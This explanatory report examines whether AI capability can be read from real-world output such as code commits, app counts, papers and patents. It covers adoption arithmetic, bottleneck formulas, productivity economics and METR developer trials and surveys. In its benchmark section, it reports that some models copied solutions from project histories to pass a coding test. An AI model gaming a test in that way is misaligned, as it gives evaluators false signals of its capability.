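# Reading AI capability from real-world output: software, start-ups, research and patents as indicators

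## What productivity footprints are and why they might reveal AI capability

A productivity footprint is a change in real-world output that may be due to artificial intelligence (AI), such as a rise in the number of apps in an app store, papers that scientists post online, or patent applications. Governments, investors and researchers mostly follow AI progress through tests that evaluators write and score. Footprints are a different kind of evidence because they come from people's ordinary work. If AI systems have become much better at writing software, there should eventually be more software. This reasoning is easy to get wrong, because a better system adds nothing to an app store until people adopt it and decide to make apps with it.

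### The terms

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. For example, a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) that can turn a shop's till records into a correct tax return has that capability even if no shopkeeper has ever asked it to. Evaluators compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules.

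A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs tests and revises software over many steps. If a dentist asks one to add a booking form to the practice's website, it finds the right files, writes the form, tests it and fixes whatever breaks. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples.

Uplift is the gain a worker gets from AI. Speed uplift is how many times faster a person does given tasks with AI than without it, and value uplift is how many times more useful AI makes the person's total work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the speed uplift is large, but the dashboard matters little to the project, so the value uplift is small. In METR's survey in early 2026, technical workers reported a median gain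 of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value.

METR (2026) illustrates the distinction with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which colleagues review before accepting). Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, a speed uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without it, a speed uplift of 1.5. Value uplift falls between those figures, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents the engineer did not write. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, as METR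 assumes for illustration, it rises by a factor of about 1.41. The range is wider when AI helps more unevenly. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, speed uplift is 1.67 on the old mix of work and 3 on the new mix, and value uplift is 2.24.

In the milder case, a count of the engineer's pull requests would double, from four to eight. An output count, which tallies items regardless of their quality, can rise much more than usefulness does, even when every item is sound.

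Adoption is the share of people or firms who use AI for a given kind of work, and how much of that work they use it for. If everyone in an office uses AI, but only to polish emails, adoption is wide but shallow. The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, cited in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), recorded use of Claude models for only 17.2% of tasks.

Suppose an app store received a thousand new apps a week before coding agents arrived and two thousand a week a year later. The extra thousand is a productivity footprint, though how much of it AI caused remains an open question. In a real example, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, examined 7,524 changes that contributors merged into the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that three AI models estimated would take an experienced developer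 more than 24 hours without AI.

### How evaluators normally measure models

The usual way to measure AI capability is to give every model the same tasks and count the successes. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that became standard after its release in 2024, consists of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). A model succeeds on a problem when its fix passes automated tests. Other benchmarks more closely resemble office work. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, professionals chose between a model's work and a human expert's without knowing which was which. METR condenses its results into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Anyone can rerun a benchmark fairly cheaply, and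 a shared benchmark lets rival groups compare results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) list many faults in benchmarks in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* but still want to keep them.

People look for other signals of AI capability partly because benchmarks become less informative over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, which means that scores no longer separate one good model from another. Developers may also tune models to the tests, on purpose or by accident. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough to grade automatically is precise enough to train on, and test questions also leak into training data. Coding benchmarks showed both problems in under five months of 2026. In February, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified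 as contaminated and recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Even a reliable score doesn't establish how useful a model is at work. METR (2026) asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. (The agents had one attempt and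 no feedback, so this is weak evidence of a hard limit on what they can do.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance, and the researcher Moritz Hardt, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), considers them fundamentally broken, though fixable.

### The case for footprints

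Real output comes from real tasks, including the messy parts that benchmarks tend to leave out. GDPval is among the more realistic benchmarks, yet Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that its prompts supply the full context of each task, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. GDPval also excludes work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats such conditions as a separate dimension, organisational difficulty, which covers how work is structured, how much coordination it needs, who governs it and what counts as good performance. According to the paper, existing benchmarks cover these conditions thinly and unevenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks measure the competence of individual systems but not how capabilities combine and scale inside a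 firm. Producing an app that customers can download involves many of these difficulties, such as choosing what to build and getting it approved by a store reviewer.

Footprints also cover far more work than a benchmark, which holds a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. Public records of code, apps and papers include the work of a huge number of people, some of whom will find uses for AI that no test designer thought of. METR lists size, low cost and breadth of tasks as the strengths of data from wide deployment. Output counts also don't require anyone to work without AI, whereas controlled trials do. METR (2026) reports that more and more developers refuse to do half their work without AI even at $50 an hour, so its trials miss the people who expect the most from AI.

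Productivity footprints also don't depend on a test-maker. App stores and patent offices did not set up their records to make any model look good. Some benchmarks are less independent. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. App stores have no answer key that could leak, but they can be flooded with apps, and Kapoor and colleagues advise store operators to prepare for spam from AI agents.

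### The case against

Patwardhan and colleagues make the main objection to footprints, that they arrive late. They class adoption rates, usage patterns and AI-driven growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as lagging indicators because electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they argue for testing models directly. The delay between a capability existing and its effect appearing in a statistic is the diffusion lag. Sarma and colleagues put it at two to four decades for the electrification of American factories. They doubt that AI will be as slow, because software spreads through the internet almost at once and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. The objection is strongest against national statistics, whereas a tally of code changes could respond within weeks of a new tool's release, because only programmers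 need to adopt it.

Still, a capability's footprint always takes some time to grow. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent did so with one avoidable human intervention, and the model use for development cost about $25. The capability clearly existed from then on, but its footprint at that point was a single app.

Footprints are also noisy. A count gives a trivial app the same weight as a useful one, and AI changes what people bother to make. Output counts include in full what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which are tasks people do only because AI has made them easy.

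Many things besides AI affect these numbers. Fees and review rules affect how many apps reach a store, interest rates affect how many companies people start, and a change in the law can raise or lower patent filings without any change in how much people invent. Data on AI use is also biased, because people use AI where it helps them most, so the gains on those tasks overstate the gains on other tasks.

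These weaknesses make flat output much harder to interpret than rising output. If output rises, its quality holds up and nothing else explains the rise, then AI is capable of at least that much in the hands of ordinary users. Flat output could mean that the models can't do the work, that few people have tried them, or that reviewers and customers can't absorb any more.

### Three questions that people confuse

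Disputes about AI progress often arise because some people are asking what the best model can do, others what typical users get from it, and others how fast either is changing. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

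Finding out what the best model can do requires best-case evidence. Benchmark scores are averages over many low-budget runs, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that they can understate a system's ability when it fails only because of a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors) or a usage limit. With a large budget and some human help past such obstacles, a few runs can show what is possible. In one such project, which cost about $20,000, Claude agents wrote a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that could build the core of the Linux operating system. Such a success shows that the task is feasible but gives little evidence of how often further attempts would succeed. A hard result, meaning a single checkable achievement that had resisted skilled people, such as the proof of an open problem, is the same kind of evidence. Output counts are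 poor evidence of what the best model can do, because one first success does not visibly change the total.

Productivity footprints are better suited to showing what typical users get from AI. That depends on the model, the users' skill, their adoption of it and the other demands of their jobs, and real output reflects all of these together.

Rates of change are the easiest to misread. Suppose a tool doubles the output of any developer who uses it. If adoption grows from 10% to 40% of developers, the tool's boost to total output also grows from 10% to 40%. The footprint has quadrupled, but the model hasn't changed. Footprints can also understate progress, when models improve quickly but people keep using them for the same few tasks.

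### The signals

Open-source software is the easiest place to look, because programmers leave a public record of their commits (saved sets of changes), the packages they publish for others to install, and contributions from outsiders. New apps, and companies that one person founds and runs alone, are evidence of whether AI can do the work of a whole team. Research output can be measured by the number of papers posted and, more concretely, by the problems solved. Patent applications record inventions that somebody thought worth paying to protect, though they usually become public only about eighteen months after filing. Company revenue and national productivity are the closest measures of economic value, but the hardest to trace to any particular model. AI companies also count their own output. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second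 quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not amount to eight times as much research.

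## The arithmetic that links capability to output

Several steps separate a better model from a higher output count, and the effect shrinks at most of them. As an invented example, suppose a phone app takes a developer 40 hours, with 16 spent writing code and 24 on other work such as talking to the client, designing screens and getting the app through review. A coding agent that writes code five times as fast cuts the 16 hours to 3.2 and the total to 27.2, so the developer can make 47% more apps. If one developer in five uses the agent, the industry could make 9.4% more. Some of that capacity never becomes apps, because clients don't want any more or developers would rather improve the ones they have. If 60% of it does, developers submit 5.6% more apps. If the store's reviewers then reject a tenth of the extra ones, the store records a rise of 5.1%.

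If developers switch to an agent that writes code ten times as fast, the recorded rise goes from 5.1% to 6.1%. If they keep the old agent and adoption doubles instead, the rise goes to 10.2%.

The demand step is easy to leave out. The Economist, in *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, observed that some estimates assume workers put all the time they save to productive use.

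### Adoption

Let a be the share of producers who use AI and u their uplift, here meaning how many times more of the counted item each of them makes. Let R be total output divided by what it would have been without AI. Producers without AI contribute 1 − a and those with it contribute a times u, which gives

R = 1 + a(u − 1)

Suppose a count has risen by 10%, so that R is 1.10. That rise is consistent with 1% of producers multiplying their output by eleven, 10% doubling it, or half increasing it by 20%. These uplifts imply very different AI capabilities, but the count is the same in each case because it fixes only the product of a and u − 1. Inferring capability from a count therefore requires a separate measurement of adoption.

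*Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that between 15.85% and 22.60% of 129,134 projects on the code-sharing website GitHub have adopted coding agents, based on traces the agents leave, such as an agent's name as co-author of a commit. If output across all those projects had risen by 10%, the uplift would be 1.63 at the lower adoption rate and 1.44 at the higher one. Programmers can also commit AI-written code under their own names, in which case true adoption is higher and the uplift smaller.

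The identity assumes that adopters and everyone else produced equally before AI. If the 10% who adopt used to make 30% of all apps, doubling their output raises the total by 30%, so a should be the adopters' share of earlier output. The identity also assumes that nobody new starts making apps. If a thousand developers make one app each and gain nothing from AI, while a hundred people who could never make an app before now make one each, the count rises by 10% with no uplift among the existing developers. The newcomers are also evidence of capability, but of a different kind. AI has enabled them to make an app, and their uplift is undefined because their earlier output was zero.

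### Bottlenecks

A worker's uplift is itself limited by the parts of the job that AI doesn't speed up. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the job takes (1 − s) + s/k of the time it used to, and the worker's output rises by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on parallel processors. With s = 0.3, a tenfold speed-up multiplies the worker's output by 1.37 and a hundredfold speed-up multiplies it by 1.42. No speed-up can take the multiplier past 1/0.7, or 1.43. Going from k = 10 to k = 100 is a large advance in capability on those tasks, but it raises the worker's output by less than 4%. If a fifth of workers use the tool, total output rises by 7.4% with the tenfold speed-up and 8.4% with the hundredfold one. Most real counts fluctuate too much to show that difference.

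Output responds much more when AI takes over a larger share of the work than when it gets faster at the share it already does. If the share s goes from 0.3 to 0.6 while the speed-up k stays at 10, the worker's output goes from 1.37 to 2.17 times the original. A count may therefore barely change through years of faster code-writing, then jump once agents can also do the testing. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, finds a similarly abrupt change in a model where a fraction of the decisions in any task are new to the agent and need a person's judgement. Human effort in the model grows in proportion to the size of the task whenever that fraction is above zero, and stops growing only when the fraction reaches zero.

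Nobody knows s for most jobs. It is the number in the title of the LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured*.

The formula is also stricter than real life, because it assumes that people keep producing everything in the same proportions. In practice they do more of whatever has become cheap. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one kind of work can stand in for another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, which is Amdahl's case. At σ = 1 people keep spending the same share of their time on each kind of work, as METR's engineer did with documents and pull requests. That is why the engineer's value uplift was 1.41, while the bottleneck formula with s = 0.5 and k = 2 gives 1.33. When people can freely move their time between tasks, the general formula is

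[(1 − s) + s·k^(σ − 1)]^(1/(σ − 1))

and for s = 0.3 it gives these gains in the value of a person's output:

| Speed-up k | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.88 | 3.98 |
| unlimited | 1.43 | 2.04 | unlimited |

σ hardly matters for small speed-ups, but for large ones it matters more than anything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the same point about a whole economy. They imagine that machines do a fixed set of tasks with infinite productivity while the people and equipment on all other tasks stay where they are. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and at σ = 0.5 infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Infinite productivity in a third of GDP, roughly half of everything paid to labour, would raise GDP by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 but more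 than triple it at σ = 0.75. Jones and Tonetti favour the low value because they see tasks as "weak links", each of which can hold back the rest. The same uncertainty about substitution prevents Kwa from using the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate a single figure for researchers' gains.

Economists have measured these losses directly in software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. After developers had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, their commits were up by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions that users install, by 30%. Developers choose when to adopt, and some may do so just as a busy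 stretch begins, which would inflate all these figures. To reduce this bias, the economists matched the two groups on twelve weeks of earlier activity. They also ran the same test on coding tools without AI, where the effects were much smaller.

They explain the shrinkage with a production chain that runs from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. For autocomplete, which helps only with typing code, the best fit to the data has an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two and a weight of 75% on the previous stage's output. Lines of code rose by 228% among autocomplete users, which the chain converts into 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. The measured rise in releases was 10%, but this isn't an independent test because the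 elasticity and weight were fitted to the same data. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would increase the number of files by only 59%.

For agents that work alongside the developer, the same calculation underpredicts files, commits and pull requests by about two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping at the later stages, which widens s as described above.

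### Hulten's theorem

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten published a rule for scaling such gains up to a whole economy. To a first approximation, when one activity becomes more efficient, total productivity rises by the size of that gain times the activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy's productivity rises by about 0.2%.

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to AI and concluded that it would raise total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He used estimates from Eloundou and colleagues that 20% of American work tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that AI could do 23% of exposed tasks profitably, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments gave an average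 saving in labour costs of 27%, or 14.4% of total costs once capital's share is counted. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%. Acemoglu then lowered the figure to 0.53% by assuming that 27% of the exposed tasks are hard for AI to learn and yield only a quarter of the gain.

The multiplication is correct, so any disagreement has to be about the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models. The 27% comes from experiments published in 2023, before coding agents, on tasks where AI already did well. Acemoglu also excludes AI that changes how scientists work, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years. On the other hand, he may have overestimated the gains by applying results from easy tasks widely, a possibility his own lower figure allows for.

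Other economists have put different inputs into much the same framework and got far larger results. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel estimated 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, against less than 0.1 for Acemoglu. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a ten-year gain of 19.9% by multiplying an exposed share of 19.9%, a productivity gain of 175.1% on those tasks and a labour share of 57%. Much of the gap between this figure and Acemoglu's comes from two differences in method. The paper makes no reduction for tasks that AI can't yet do profitably, and it uses a productivity gain, which can exceed 100%, instead of a cost saving, which can't. If 175.1% is the rise in output per hour, the work takes 64% less time, and using that saving instead lowers the total to 7.2%. Also applying Acemoglu's 23% for the share of exposed tasks that AI can do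 profitably lowers it to 1.7%.

Tamkin and McCrory (2025) used records of conversations with Claude to estimate a gain of about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 11% by the natural logarithm of 5 gives roughly 17% (the logarithm is the right form for large gains when σ = 1). METR suspects this estimate is too high because the task categories are broad. For example, Claude may translate one paragraph five times as fast without speeding up everything else a professional translator does.

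In principle, the theorem can also be used to estimate AI's effect from measured productivity. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives preliminary growth in American nonfarm labour productivity of 2.8% a year for the fourth quarter of 2025. Suppose it would have been 1.8% without AI. The remaining percentage point equals the share of tasks on which people use AI times the average saving on them, so AI might be saving 10% on a tenth of tasks, or 50% on a fiftieth. If productivity would have grown by 2.3% anyway, AI's contribution halves, and at 2.8% it disappears. Acemoglu's forecast works out at less than 0.07 points a year, far too small to detect when reasonable guesses about the baseline differ by half a point. A gain of a full point a year would be easier to detect, and would exceed his ten-year total in a single year. Even then, the statistic would not show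 whether AI had improved or spread, and labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment.

### What a flat count is worth as evidence

Much commentary on AI starts from an output statistic that has not changed. How much this should affect anyone's view of AI capability depends mostly on adoption, as a small Bayes' rule calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose current AI either doubles the output of app developers who use it (strong) or raises it by 5% (weak), and that the two seem equally likely at the start. Now suppose the year's count of new apps is flat, meaning within its usual year-to-year variation.

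If 2% of developers use AI, the adoption identity implies that strong AI would have raised the count by 2% and weak AI by 0.1%. Either increase would probably be too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose the chance of a flat count is 90% if AI is strong and 95% if it is weak. A flat count then lowers the probability that AI is strong only from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 49%.

Suppose instead that half of developers use AI. Strong AI should now have raised the count by 50%, which would be hard to miss. The count could still stay flat, because reviewers might be overwhelmed or customers uninterested, so suppose the chance of a flat count is 10% if AI is strong and 80% if it is weak. Seeing a flat count then lowers the probability that AI is strong to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.80), or 11%.

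That result depends heavily on the 10% chance assigned to a flat count under strong AI. Someone who thinks a bottleneck in the later stages is quite likely might put that chance at 40%, and would then get 33%. Demirer and colleagues' findings are a reason to take the possibility of such a bottleneck seriously for software.

Often nobody knows how many people use AI. If adoption of 2% and of 50% seem equally likely, whatever the quality of the AI, the flat count is partly evidence of low adoption. It lowers the probability of strong AI to 36% and raises the probability of low adoption from 50% to 67%. Adoption also depends on quality, because people drop tools that don't help them. If developers still ignore a tool that has been cheap and well known for years, that is evidence against the tool, but it would mean very little in the first month.

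### How counts go wrong

All of this assumes that output is counted accurately, but AI can distort the count, most commonly by increasing the number of low-quality products. When making something becomes easier, people publish things they would once have abandoned. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that new book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of new apps in Apple's App Store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. If the number of new apps had doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen by only a third, from 21 to 28 for every hundred original apps. Weighting each item by its use corrects for some of this but delays the measurement, because good new products need time to find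 users.

Padding makes each item bigger or splits it into more pieces. Coding agents tend to write wordier code than people do, so lines of code are the easiest measure to inflate. Commits are harder to inflate, though a programmer can split one change into several. Demirer and colleagues found that the average commit did not shrink after developers adopted AI. Repairs can also inflate the count, because each fix for a fault that AI introduced adds a commit. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, found in 2025 that AI adoption is associated with faster but less stable delivery, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026).

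A few spammers can shift the total. In the adoption identity, if one producer in a thousand uses AI to turn out 101 times as many items, the count rises by 10%, the same as if one producer in ten doubled their output. Counting the people who publish at least one item, or capping how many items each person can add to the total, removes most of this effect unless spammers open many accounts.

Changes to a store's fees and review rules also affect its app count, and removals cause a less obvious error. Suppose a store accepts 1,000 new apps every year and deletes a tenth of its older apps each year. A researcher who downloads today's catalogue will find 1,000 apps from this year, 900 from last year and 810 from the year before, and may report that new apps are growing by 11% a year when their number is constant. Demirer and colleagues avoid this error by combining catalogues saved at different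 dates. They still find the Google Play series hard to interpret, because Google removes far more apps than the other stores do.

Finally, when managers judge programmers by their commits, or universities judge scientists by their papers, people produce more commits and papers whether or not they get more done. This pressure existed long before AI, but padding took effort, which limited it. An agent that can split a commit or write a marginal paper in minutes removes that limit, so the people under the most pressure to raise their counts gain the most from using AI.

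## What experiments and surveys say about individual speed-up

The adoption identity can turn an output count into evidence about AI only if we know u, the factor by which AI multiplies each user's output. Researchers have timed people with and without AI, asked them how much faster they have become, and counted what they finish at work. The results range from slightly slower to three times as fast.

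### METR's trial of early 2025

The best-known measurement is a randomised trial of AI tools from February to June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't look more productive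 by writing longer code or splitting one change into two.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that would fit the data) of 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long (the correlation between forecast and actual time was about 0.6), so their error was mostly in judging AI's effect.

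To find out why, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, including how well the programmers already knew the projects and the size of those projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The AI was also unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and checking and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time. None of these conditions applies to someone building a small app from scratch, and the trial is consistent with a large speed-up there. With only 16 programmers, the evidence for any single explanation is weak.

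On the tasks with AI, the programmers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take. Someone measuring productivity by lines of code would have seen a large gain, even though the tools made the work slower.

### The repeat and the missing control group

The tools improved quickly, and METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. This means they worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include zero change, so the data don't rule out no effect for either group.

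METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because they leave out the developers who refused to work without AI, as well as many tasks. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss most of the speed-up from AI if developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 70% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 5%, but the saving across all ten is 31%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up, although the missing developers and tasks seem to be a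 minority, which limits the bias. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people who would have worked without AI for higher pay.

Coding agents caused another problem, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent spends 40 minutes on one bug while its user fixes another, it's unclear how many of those minutes to count toward the first bug. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

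This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI gets better, because the developers who gain most from it are the least willing to work without it. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might help. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but METR expects even more developers would then refuse to join.

### What people say about themselves

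Surveys ask people to estimate AI's effect on their work without having them stop using it. In the early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers that produced the median speed uplift of 3, METR also asked about value. One question was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The median value uplift ranged from 1.4 to 2 across three such questions. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 in March 2027.

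METR also compared some of the most extreme claims with public output. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains, at least judging by what outsiders can see. Two others described work that METR doubts agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thinks the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

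The sample is also a poor guide to programmers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Those developers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's median of 3 by the same factor gives 2. That is a rough guess, because it applies an error made by 16 people with older tools to a different population.

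*Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a much smaller speed-up in a survey of 2,898 engineers who use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Although 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. Saving an hour in a 40-hour week is a speed uplift of less than 1.03. The tools, people and questions differ from METR's. Time saved over a whole week includes meetings and reading that AI hardly affects, whereas METR's speed question was about the tasks people did with AI. Nearly 400 of the engineers were very satisfied despite saving only half an hour a week, so satisfaction with a tool is a weak sign of how much time it saves.

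### What people finish at work

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that programmers direct by typing commands in a terminal. They looked at engineers who were using either tool in the second week of January 2026, and used data on colleagues who never used the tools to estimate how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without them. Through the end of April, the engineers merged 24% more pull requests than estimated, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

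The engineers chose for themselves whether to use the tools, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the estimate does not account for. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues applied the same method as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found an effect of −1.1%, indistinguishable from zero. The gain also persisted, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference well within the noise. They contrast this with an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, where the gain had vanished by the third month.

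Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more when they used them on five days or more. Some of this difference may arise because a week full of small, easy changes suits an agent and also produces many pull requests, so the researchers treat the pattern as an association.

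The 24% is also a gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI, since Microsoft's engineers had had other versions of Copilot for years. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three earlier experiments that did compare AI with no AI, at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Together they found that AI increased completed tasks by 26% across 4,867 developers, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The similarity between the two figures is a coincidence, because they measure different tools against different starting points. Becker and colleagues also object that counts of completed tasks can be padded. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that other randomised field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests.

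Agents can still hinder specialised work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a very small industry trial in which robotics developers did six tasks, some with an agent and some without. On the first day, developers with the agent finished only 3 of their 12 attempts within the time limit, and on every task they took at least as long as those without it. In one task with a 30-minute limit, the two developers without AI finished in 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. The trial is too small to show how common such cases are, but it illustrates that an average for software is a poor guide to any one part of it.

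### Comparing one model with another

If people won't work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed uplift of 1.8.

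Participants could not withhold tasks and did not have to work without AI. However, the result comes from a single task with a clear number to improve, which lets an agent test its own ideas, and much programming has no such number. The study also counted only active human time, so the 1.8 may partly reflect how long each model could usefully work unattended.

The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as working alone, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, Fable 5 would make them 1.8 times as fast. A series of such comparisons could track progress from one model to the next, but the first would have to compare a model with no AI, and developers now refuse to take part in such tests.

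A US export-control directive created an accidental experiment on 12 June 2026, when it cut off all access to Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after the model's release. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the first group had Fable 5, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

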